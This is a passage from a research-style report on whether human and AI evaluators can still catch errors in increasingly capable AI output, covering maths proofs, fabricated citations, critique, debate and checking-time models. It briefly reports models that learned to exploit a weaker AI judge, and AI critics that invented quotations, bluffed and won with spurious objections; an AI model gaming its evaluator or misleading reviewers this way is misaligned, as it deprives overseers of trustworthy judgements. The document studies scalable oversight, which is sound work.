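Mathematicians have caught some AI errors in public. The First Proof project, whose second round of refereeing was covered in the previous section, began in February 2026 as an informal experiment. The organisers released ten research problems that they had solved but not published, and gave anyone a week to attempt them. Scientific American reported that in the organisers' own trials, AI systems produced confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct. Such an error rate is rarely available, and the organisers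 could calculate it because they already had solutions to compare the proofs with.

OpenAI ran an internal model on the same problems and published its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, it reported in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it no longer thought its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, having read the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. It still thought five other proofs had a high chance of being correct, and several more were under review.

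One failure among six favoured proofs is too little evidence to estimate an error rate, especially as nobody had given a final verdict on the other five. OpenAI's staff had also chosen the best of several attempts for some problems and, after feedback from experts, asked the model to clarify parts of some proofs. The flawed proof had therefore passed at least the company's own judgement. The flaw was found within a week because a human solution existed and many specialists were looking, conditions that apply to few research papers.

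The public discussion didn't settle every case. Harvard's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* describes some of the first-round solutions as "nearly impossible to vet for correctness", which is one reason the organisers recruited paid referees for the second round. Even then, the verdicts depended on where the referees drew the line between a repairable proof and a wrong one. Abouzaid and colleagues told them to ask for only minor revisions if they were confident enough that a specialist could fix the gap that they wouldn't need to see the correction. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives the best system's score as "six or seven" out of ten because some answers fell close to that line.

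A proof that passes in this way contains a known gap that nobody has filled. If the gap turns out to be harder to fill than the referee expected, the result is another recorded error that expert review let through. A referee can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting a proof that turns out to be easy to repair, though people have less reason to revisit a rejected proof.

The problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős have attracted even more attempts, and AI systems have solved several of them. There is no comparable count of proposed solutions and errors, or record of who found the errors. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* explains that a full count is unlikely because anyone can try a problem, and nobody knows how many people have tried or which models they used. Readers can't tell from a list of accepted solutions how many wrong ones reviewers had to reject, or from a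 list of withdrawn solutions how many errors reviewers missed.

### Where a computer checks the proof

One way around the problem is to have a computer check the argument instead of people. Mathematicians and AI systems can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) includes 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and accepts only solutions in Lean. Five AI systems each had a budget of \$300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%).

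Here, a proof's length, tone and attention to routine detail don't affect the verdict. Neither does how far the system's ability exceeds the reviewer's, because checking a proof doesn't require understanding the idea behind it. The benchmark's checker is designed to withstand deliberate attempts to cheat.

People still have to review the formal statements, as they did for the Annals theorems. Epoch AI took 50 of the 68 statements from an existing project and had AI write the other 18. Those 18 are fairly simple and passed an initial review, but Epoch AI's team are not Lean experts and were seeking more expert review. As the selection argument would suggest, an incorrect statement may be much easier to prove than the real problem, so systems would tend to solve the faulty statements first. The top score is two, so one faulty statement could account for half of it.

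Still, checking the statement is a much smaller job than refereeing a proof. The statement may be a few lines long, and a reviewer can check it once for all the systems that attempt the problem. Her accuracy then depends on how hard the statement is to understand, not on how sophisticated the proofs become.

### References that nobody looked up

Reviewers also miss errors that take almost no expertise to find. Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper, and the tool inserted a reference to a nonexistent source. The journal noticed before publication. *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work* (Bove, 2026) describes the audit that followed, which Topaz and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in May 2026.

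The audit covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and 97 million references. It found more than 4,000 fabricated references in nearly 3,000 papers, or about one paper in 800. The rate rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Topaz considers AI a likely cause of the increase, which became much steeper in 2024, though not all of the fabricated references came from AI. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, which suggests that their authors didn't intend to deceive anyone.

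The number in print depends on how many fabricated references authors submit and what share of them journals miss, so the tenfold rise doesn't mean that reviewers became ten times worse. If ten times as many manuscripts contained a fabricated reference and journals kept missing the same share, the published rate would rise about tenfold. Journals could even have become better at catching them. The count excludes fabricated references that journals caught, such as Topaz's own, and nobody knows how many of those there were.

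It is also doubtful that these references fooled many reviewers. A reference to a nonexistent paper can look ordinary, but a quick search will usually expose it, so many were probably missed because nobody searched. Journals vary widely in how they verify references, and only some use software to do it. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had not been retracted. That figure is hard to interpret too, since a journal that learns of one false reference might correct the paper instead of retracting it.

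Wider use of such software could remove most of these errors without making human reviewers any more careful. References that exist but don't support the claim, like those First Proof's referees found, are harder to catch, and an audit that checks only whether sources exist would miss them.

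## Whether assistance restores evaluators' accuracy

A program that looks up references catches errors that reviewers miss because they don't check. Researchers hope that AI assistance can also catch errors that take more skill to find. They call this scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise systems with more knowledge or ability than they have. If it works, a decline in unaided evaluators' accuracy would matter much less, because nobody would have to rely on them alone.

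An aid can raise overall accuracy without helping anyone notice an error, because people can copy a good assistant's answers. A better test is how accurate people are when the AI system is wrong, and whether they are more accurate overall than someone who accepts every answer.

### Critiques written by AI

The simplest aid is a list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to criticise summaries. Labellers read a summary of some aspect of a text and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight AI-written criticisms, which they could copy or edit.

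In one condition, labellers reviewed summaries whose writers had deliberately included a subtle flaw. They found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the AI's help, so even assisted labellers missed more than half of these flaws. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The summaries' writers judged 71% of the assisted labellers' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted labellers', so the help didn't make the criticisms much less reliable. Labellers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the AI's criticisms may partly have replaced reading.

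In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could check the critiques against it, which they couldn't do with a model's own undiscovered errors. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

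CriticGPT caught far more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and less to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

McAleese and colleagues also tested the critics on errors that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's output. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than contractors working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT reported many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people did. The contractors who worked with it filtered some of these out, so the teams fell in between. Longer lists of problems were more likely to include the real bug but also more likely to include a false one, and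 the researchers did not know what balance between the two would be best for training. The test used only bugs that a rater had already caught, so it leaves out the errors that people miss.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who saw no critique rated only 6% of "flawless" answers as poorly.

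The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so the comparison doesn't show that the critiques made people four times as good at noticing errors. If CriticGPT had flagged a quarter of all the answers, including every poor one that a second rater would have noticed anyway, the figure would be 24% even if reading the critiques helped nobody. Directing reviewers to poor answers is still useful, but it is different from helping them notice errors in an answer they are already reading.

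### Questioning the model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people could chat with one of Anthropic's early models before answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from academic and professional exams. Others were about long stories and had a limit of five minutes each.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading questions |
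|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (estimated), or readers with no time limit | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did much better than either did alone. However, each task had only five participants, and Bowman and colleagues excluded the best one from each because that person had beaten the model without help. They also revealed the correct answer after every question, which isn't possible when supervising a system on problems without known answers.

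The gain on exam questions may have required little skill at spotting errors. If people who scored 57.2% on four-option questions without help either knew an answer or guessed, they knew about 43% of the answers. If they then answered those questions themselves and copied the model on the rest, and the model was right on 57.2% of the rest, they would have scored 75.6%, almost exactly their actual score with the model's help.

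Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggest a similar explanation. On the exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest works only while people know things the model doesn't. If the model were right 98% of the time, this strategy would add at most two percentage points. The reading result is harder to explain this way, because participants often asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

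Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions about law, medicine and Lojban (an invented language) that few participants could answer themselves. In the first, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5, whose initial answers were right on three out of four questions. The participants scored 71%, so they would have done better by copying those answers. Half of them had first read AI-written arguments for both options. This group did better than the other half on the questions the model got wrong, but its overall advantage was not statistically significant.

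In the second experiment, people had far more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers, which were again right 75% of the time. After reading the answer, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each of 48 questions online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. Experts had reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 got wrong and thought each contained at least one suggestion likely to point a non-expert in the right direction.

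Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers as they researched them, even when the answers were wrong. This fits confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The questions may also have been hard to research, but that alone would not explain participants' growing confidence in wrong answers.

### One adviser or two

Debate is meant to counter this bias. Two people or AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. Researchers hope that, between equally capable opponents, a false claim is easier to expose than to defend. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

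Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used reading questions about stories that the judges could not see. The debaters could read the story and reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had GPT-4o argue about claims concerning COVID-19 before 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views of the disease. The judges in both experiments were human:

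| Experiment | Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | With a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People, many of them competitive debaters | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70% | 60% |

In the first experiment, more skilled human debaters made debate work better and the single adviser work worse. Michael and colleagues expect this to continue as AI systems become better at arguing. They traced 52% of judges' errors under a single adviser to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do better. In debates, 46% of errors came from the honest debater's mistakes, which a more skilled debater would make less often.

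People and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides skill, so comparing them as debaters gives only weak evidence of a trend, but later experiments with AI debaters mostly support it. Khan and colleagues varied the strength of the models in 2024. McAleese and colleagues report that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, while Recchia and colleagues report that stronger single advisers made judges less accurate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised an AI judge's accuracy by four percentage points, and training single advisers made no difference. Two advisers who never saw each other's arguments helped the judge almost as much as a debate did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from hearing a case for both answers, and the rebuttals may add little.

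Rahman and colleagues also recorded what people believed beforehand, so their figures show how much a wrong adviser lowered accuracy. In the 230 sessions where the adviser argued for the wrong answer, people were right 61% of the time before the advice and 37% afterwards. When the adviser was right, people's accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. People accepted 84% of right advice and 63% of wrong advice, a Youden's J of only 0.21.

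Debate beat the single adviser by ten points, but it raised judges' accuracy by only seven points over their unaided first answers, from 63% to 70%. Most of its advantage over the adviser came from judges with mainstream beliefs, whom the adviser had made less accurate. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and a single adviser was not statistically significant.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

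Experiments with AI judges have tested when hearing from a critic helps the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model answered a programming or logic problem, the same model acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The judge could see the whole problem and answer.

In three of five pairings, the critic improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The share of wrong answers accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic did not help in the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only if it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the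 critic's claims instead of repeating them. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

Five pairings are not enough to separate the effects of these conditions from those of the models' general ability, since the successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Further rounds of argument added no benefit beyond that of a single critique.

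In the successful pairings, the judge scored within three points of the critic. That is a large gain for a weak judge, but it suggests that the judge will usually miss errors that the critic misses.

Training is a harder test of this arrangement. Kenton and colleagues, whose mathematics model had learned to exploit a weaker AI judge, repeated the training with a critic. The same model played the critic, and in that role it earned more reward the more often the judge rejected a solution. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held steady for much longer. The accuracy of the model's solutions peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near that peak. This stability matters more than the extra two points when developers have no answer key.

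Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer critiques and won almost every case by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed, although letting the solver reply recovered some of the lost accuracy. They also describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The selection argument also applies to assistants, because training that rewards a critic for convincing the evaluator favours misleading critiques that the evaluator fails to check.

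Developers can instead train the model to write answers that are easier to check. This helped Kirchner and colleagues' contractors but reduced the model's own accuracy. Those contractors, however, could have solved the primary-school problems themselves. It is harder to know what a checkable answer would look like when evaluators could never have reached the answer themselves, though a proof that a computer can verify is one example.

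### When the assistant is no better than the system

An assistant is often the same model as the system it helps to judge, or one of similar ability. Saunders and colleagues tested whether such an assistant gets better at criticising outputs as fast as the outputs become harder to criticise. The share of summaries in which labellers found no flaw rose from less than 15% for the weakest model to more than 30% for the best. Among summaries with a known flaw, the better models' were still harder to criticise. But the models' ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster than this difficulty increased.

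This is the most encouraging result so far, though it comes from 2022 models. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetizing words, and Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think it was fundamental. An assistant that detects a flaw but can't describe it doesn't help the evaluator, so they also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could explain the flaw to a person. They found no clear sign that the gap was closing.

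An assistant can't point out a mistake that it would make itself. It may even spread that mistake to people who would otherwise have avoided it. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Some people had no help. Others saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order. A third group used Google's Gemini, which divided the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. The table gives the accuracy of the most common answer among three people:

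| Aid | On questions the model got wrong | On questions the model got right | On all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points | 62.5% → 61.7% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points | 62.5% → 64.5% |

Assistance barely changed overall accuracy, but people with help did much worse on questions the models got wrong. Sonnet was wrong on about 1,370 questions. Unaided groups answered about 500 of those correctly, while groups with Sonnet's help answered about 280 correctly. People recognized 89.7% of unsafe detailed plans as unsafe without help, 81.2% with Sonnet and 84.9% with Gemini.

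Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the aids caused the decline. On two sets of factual questions, the assistants lacked the web search that the models had when answering alone, so some of the advice may have been worse than the models' own answers. Still, people seemed to defer to the aids. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another of its candidates was right, people who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time on one set of questions and 16% on another. On questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people mostly reviewed its work.

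The newest experiment with human evaluators in this section is the closest to present conditions, because the others used models from 2022 to 2024. It found that assisted people were worse at catching the model's errors. People's mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other, so unaided people could correct errors that a second AI system would often have shared. The experiment suggests that assistance weakened this ability.

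An aid might preserve more of that independence if it withheld its answer. Shi and colleagues cite Jain and colleagues (2026), who found that people relied on AI more appropriately when they received search results and evidence without the model's verdict. Another option is to ask people to commit to an answer before they see the model's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing both approaches on questions where the model is confidently wrong.

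## Checking time and effort as a hidden variable

AI assistance can slow evaluators down. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human raters checked factual claims with several kinds of help. Every kind made them spend longer on each claim, as did a bonus payment. People with help may therefore catch more errors partly because they look for longer, and a study that doesn't record time can't separate the effect of the extra time from the effect of the help itself.

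The same problem affects any error detection rate. Evaluators who catch 40% of errors in three minutes might catch nearly all of them in an hour, or they might still catch only 40%. Paying them to spend more time would help only in the first case.

### A simple model of checking

As an illustration, suppose the chance that an evaluator has found an error after $t$ minutes is

$$c\,(1 - e^{-rt}).$$

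Here $c$ is the share of errors she could ever recognise, and $r$ is how fast she finds those. More sophisticated outputs lower $r$, $c$ or both.

| | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick to find ($c = 1$, $r = 0.2$) | 18% | 45% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Slow to find ($c = 1$, $r = 0.05$) | 5% | 14% | 39% | 86% | 100% |
| Partly beyond her ($c = 0.6$, $r = 0.2$) | 11% | 27% | 52% | 60% | 60% |

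With ten minutes, the evaluator catches 86% of the quick errors and 39% of the slow ones. This gap comes from a lack of time, since she catches 86% of the slow errors when given 40 minutes. But if she can recognise only 60% of the errors, she lacks the ability to catch the rest, however long she spends.

The measured decline from quick errors to slow ones also depends on the time limit. It is 13 percentage points at one minute, 47 at ten minutes, and almost zero at two hours. Researchers who chose a ten-minute limit would report nearly the largest decline possible.

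A single time limit can't distinguish slowness from inability. At ten minutes the evaluator does worse on the slow errors than on the ones partly beyond her, but at 40 minutes she does much better on them. Two limits are enough, at least in the model. If $s_1$ is the detection rate after some amount of time and $s_2$ is the rate after twice as long, then

$$c = \frac{s_1^2}{2s_1 - s_2}.$$

Suppose an evaluator catches 39% of errors in ten minutes. If she catches 63% in twenty, her limit $c$ is about 1 and she only needs more time. If she catches 45% in twenty, $c$ is about 0.46, so she is already close to her limit.

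The curve comes from the theory of searching for hidden objects. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) uses the version with $c = 1$ to study the checking of AI drafts, and traces it to Koopman's 1946 work. In real checking, if some errors are easy to find and others take very long, the detection rate climbs quickly and then seems to level off, which looks like a limit of ability even if the reviewer would eventually find the rest. The model also ignores correct outputs that she wrongly rejects. And $c$ is fixed only for the length of a review, because someone with a year to spare could learn the subject.

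### Three minutes, ten minutes and no limit

In Wen and colleagues' experiment, readers used all of their three minutes on both the original model's outputs and the preference-trained model's. Programmers, who had ten minutes, averaged 9 minutes on the original model's programs and 9.3 minutes on the trained model's, but made more mistakes on the trained model's. Since the time hardly changed, $r$ or $c$ must have fallen.

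If only $r$ fell, and $c$ was 1 throughout, then based on the published detection rates, programmers would have needed about 15 minutes per program instead of 9 to make up for the decline, and readers between 6 and 7 minutes per question instead of 3. This is rough, partly because a reader choosing between two options can reject a wrong answer by guessing. But it suggests that a few more minutes per item could reverse a decline that looks alarming, provided that the evaluators were only slow.

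That is plausible for the reading task. An average passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the evaluators could read only about a fifth of the text. In Bowman and colleagues' study, readers with a five-minute limit scored about half as high as readers with no limit. An ordinary careful reader could therefore have caught most of what the hurried readers missed.

It is harder to tell whether lack of time explains the errors on the programming task. A student who doesn't think of the unusual input that breaks a program might never write the test that exposes the bug, however long she has. But the CriticGPT researchers blamed their contractors' missed bugs mainly on short reviews, even though the contractors spent about 50 minutes on each program. Wen and colleagues call their own time limits decent but not generous. They also note that the public ratings developers use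 often come from people who spend perhaps a minute on an answer.

The clearest case of a low $c$ is GPQA's non-experts, who barely benefited from half an hour of searching per question. Extra time can also do harm, which the model doesn't allow for. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers as they researched them.

### Few experiments vary the time

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, in which researchers randomly give evaluators different amounts of time to judge the same AI outputs. *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of how people respond to AI-generated disinformation, has a weaker substitute. It splits people's judgements at the median time of 34 seconds:

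| | Faster judgements | Slower judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct about whether the content was true | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Correct about whether AI had produced it | 47.8% | 56.4% |

Participants chose their own pace, so the slower judgements may have come from more careful people or from different items. The study presents the comparison as exploratory because each person contributed many judgements and the analysis doesn't adjust for that.

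Lijo reanalyses a randomised experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked a task that GPT-4 handled badly and gave it to management consultants. Consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them reached the right answer. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes, and 70.6% were right. A third group, given both GPT-4 and an overview of prompting, took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right.

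The groups that spent less time made more mistakes, but the experiment varied the tool and let the consultants decide how long to work. Lijo suggests two explanations that the data can't distinguish between. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have judged correctly that a mistake in an experiment wasn't worth much effort to prevent.

### When it makes sense to check less

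Evaluators who choose how long to spend checking will normally spend less time on a more reliable model's outputs. They can then catch a much smaller share of its errors, even if those errors are no harder to notice.

Lijo works through a case with $c = 1$ and $r = 0.2$. A missed error costs somebody ten hours later on, while one caught now takes ten minutes to fix, so catching it saves 590 minutes. If the model's drafts contain an error with probability $q$, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

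$$q e^{-0.2t} \times 0.2 \times 590 > 1.$$

The first factor, $q e^{-0.2t}$, is the chance that the draft contains an error she hasn't found yet. She should stop once it has fallen to about 0.85%, wherever it started. Applying this rule to models of different quality gives:

| Share of drafts with an error | Minutes spent checking | Error detection rate | Errors missed per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
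| 20% | 15.8 | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0% | 5 |

By the usual measure, this evaluator becomes much worse as the model improves. Yet she misses no more errors than before, saves a lot of time, and is behaving sensibly. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, and Lijo finds that the number of missed errors does not stay constant under other curves. But the general pattern means that a falling detection rate in ordinary work is weak evidence that errors have become more convincing. Experiments that fix the checking time are less affected by this problem, though people can still pay less attention.

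The rule works only if she knows the model's error rate, and she can learn that only by checking. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.85%, she would need to audit about 350 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. Someone who relies on a model's reputation instead may stop checking too early.

Lijo tested how a false reputation for accuracy affects an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked one-page briefs containing nine financial figures and could look up the true values line by line. Its instructions assigned a penalty to each lookup and each missed error. Of 40 briefs, 12 contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate of 30%, it caught all 12. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 of the 12 errors.

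The reviewer looked up lines less often, but it corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the errors hadn't become more convincing. Also telling the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped, and it still missed 7 of the 12 errors.

This result comes from one AI model responding to prices in its prompt, so it doesn't show how people would behave. People have a related weakness when they search images, where they tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare. Lijo's experiment was too small at low error rates to test for a similar effect.

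### Who has to answer for the check

How long people spend checking also depends on whether anyone expects them to check. In *When humans stop thinking* (2026), Le and Kunz studied "AI complacency", the tendency to deliberately skip validating AI-generated content, even when it contains errors. They ran six experiments with 1,370 participants, including 160 service employees. Participants with little accountability for monitoring the AI's output were more complacent and more likely to confirm false information. Heavy workloads and complex tasks made this worse.

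According to a summary on the website of SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, the main cause was neither overconfidence in AI nor a lack of technical skill. That ranking of causes seems less secure than the finding that accountability matters, since the experiments mainly varied accountability. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes the cause as nobody paying attention to the errors. Le and Kunz's explanation is more specific and more useful to an employer, because it traces that neglect to not making anyone responsible for the checking.

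Heavy workloads also matter because, according to Axios, double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves. An employer who counts on those savings may leave no time for review. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes this pressure at hackathons, where teams build software against a deadline. Some participants preferred to have AI write code in small pieces that they could review, but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny when time ran short. They also said they couldn't judge the output in fields they didn't understand. These problems correspond to too little $t$ and too low a $c$, respectively, and a longer deadline would fix only the first.

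Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About 75% of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time. "Some of the time" could mean one answer in twenty, and the figure doesn't show how long they spent checking or what they found.

### How long current work takes to review

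The best available comparison of doing a task with reviewing it comes from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks. By Lijo's account, experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. Review took 27% as long as the work, so an expert who reviews every output can work at most about 3.6 times as fast with GPT-5, however good its drafts are. GDPval assumes that reviewers miss nothing, so finding every error might take longer than 109 minutes.

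METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Suppose a model completes a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. Checking the result would take about seven hours if review still took 27% as long as the work, but about 20 minutes at the ratio in Leike's example of conference papers, 12 hours of reviewing for 1,000 of writing. Nobody seems to have measured which ratio is closer for current AI-written code, proofs or reports.

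*Managing Verification Debt* (2026) argues that no fixed ratio exists, because the time needed depends on how novel the work is, what evidence comes with it, how much the reviewer knows and what is at stake. More capable models can help with checking, but they can also give researchers more interconnected material to assess and take them into fields outside their expertise, which would lower $c$ as well as $r$.

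Volume alone can lower the detection rate. If an evaluator with $r = 0.2$ receives five times as many outputs but works the same hours, her time for each output falls from ten minutes to two, and she catches 33% of the errors instead of 86%.

METR's update also included open-ended tasks, where no program can check the result. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none useful. Polished proposals evidently didn't persuade the researchers, but without an answer key, nobody can calculate how often their verdicts were right.

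Longer tasks also make measurement more expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Experiments on evaluators would face similar costs, since researchers have to establish which outputs are wrong and then pay other people to review them. This may be one reason most of the published declines in evaluator accuracy come from checks that lasted minutes.

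### Which declines more time could remove

Extra time would probably remove much of the decline in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment on a model rewarded only for correct answers, because the contractors had just 45 seconds per solution. It would probably also help in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where nobody had time to finish the passage containing the evidence. The judges of competition proofs also seem capable of catching many of the errors they overlooked, because a second judge with the same training often found them.

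More time would help lay readers of specialist answers much less, unless they used it to learn the subject. It also wouldn't much help the Greek teachers who let a harsh mark stand when it was labeled as coming from an AI, since checking the mark took only seconds. They lacked a reason to check, or the willingness to overrule the algorithm.

Zhu and colleagues' AI raters had to answer yes or no immediately after seeing an explanation, so haste could have caused some of their trouble with stronger models' errors. But the AI judges in Zhou, Xu and colleagues' larger comparison reasoned before giving a verdict, and their detection rates still fell steeply. At least for AI judges, reasoning first did not remove the decline, though that comparison didn't test how much further reasoning would have helped.

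In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment, it is still unclear whether the programmers were only slower at finding the trained model's errors or would have missed many of them even with more time. Giving them twice as long would be a fairly easy way to find out. If they were only slower, their detection rate should rise from 52% to about 77%. If it rose to only 55% or 60%, most of the remaining errors would be ones they were unlikely to recognise however long they looked.

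## Separating harder tasks from more convincing errors

A stronger model's errors can seem harder to catch because evaluators have little time to check them or because the questions are harder. Most of a stronger model's remaining mistakes are on hard questions, so evaluators can miss a larger share of them even if no error has become more convincing.

Suppose evaluators catch 80% of errors on easy questions and 40% on hard ones, whichever model made them. The table follows 100 errors from each of two models:

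| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on easy questions | 50, of which 40 caught | 10, of which 8 caught |
| Errors on hard questions | 50, of which 20 caught | 90, of which 36 caught |
| Error detection rate | 60% | 44% |

Difficulty accounts for the entire 16-percentage-point fall in the detection rate. A researcher who compared the models separately on easy and hard questions would find no difference in detection rate.

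Zhou, Xu and colleagues sorted the problems their AI judges assessed into four difficulty groups, based on how often 15 models solved them. Judges accepted more of the right answers on easier problems, but the share of wrong answers they rejected did not consistently rise or fall with difficulty. This may be because the judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. A judge whose own solution is wrong will reject most answers that differ from it, right or wrong, so it can reject a wrong answer without finding the error.

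People may respond to difficulty in different ways. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers seemed to defer when a question was too hard for them. If people tend to do this, difficulty will lower their detection rate, as in the example.

### A model of detection

A simple statistical model keeps the possible causes apart. Let $P$ be the chance that evaluator $i$ catches the error in output $k$, an answer to question $j$, after $t$ minutes. Then

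$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_i + \gamma \ln t - b_j - s_k.$$

The left side is the log-odds of detection, which is 0 when $P$ is 50%, 1.39 when it is 80% and −0.41 when it is 40%. On the right, $\theta_i$ is the evaluator's skill, $\gamma$ is how much extra time helps, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $s_k$ is the output's sophistication. In the example, $b$ is 1.79 higher for hard questions than for easy ones, and $s$ is the same for both models.

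If each question comes with only one answer, no amount of data can separate the question's difficulty, $b$, from the answer's sophistication, $s$, because adding 1 to $b$ and subtracting 1 from $s$ leaves every prediction unchanged. Researchers need at least two wrong answers to the same question, so that $b$ cancels when they compare the answers. They also need to fix the checking time and assign evaluators at random, so that $t$ and $\theta$ don't differ between the models.

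Right answers are necessary too. An evaluator who rejects everything catches every error, and the model would credit her with enormous skill.

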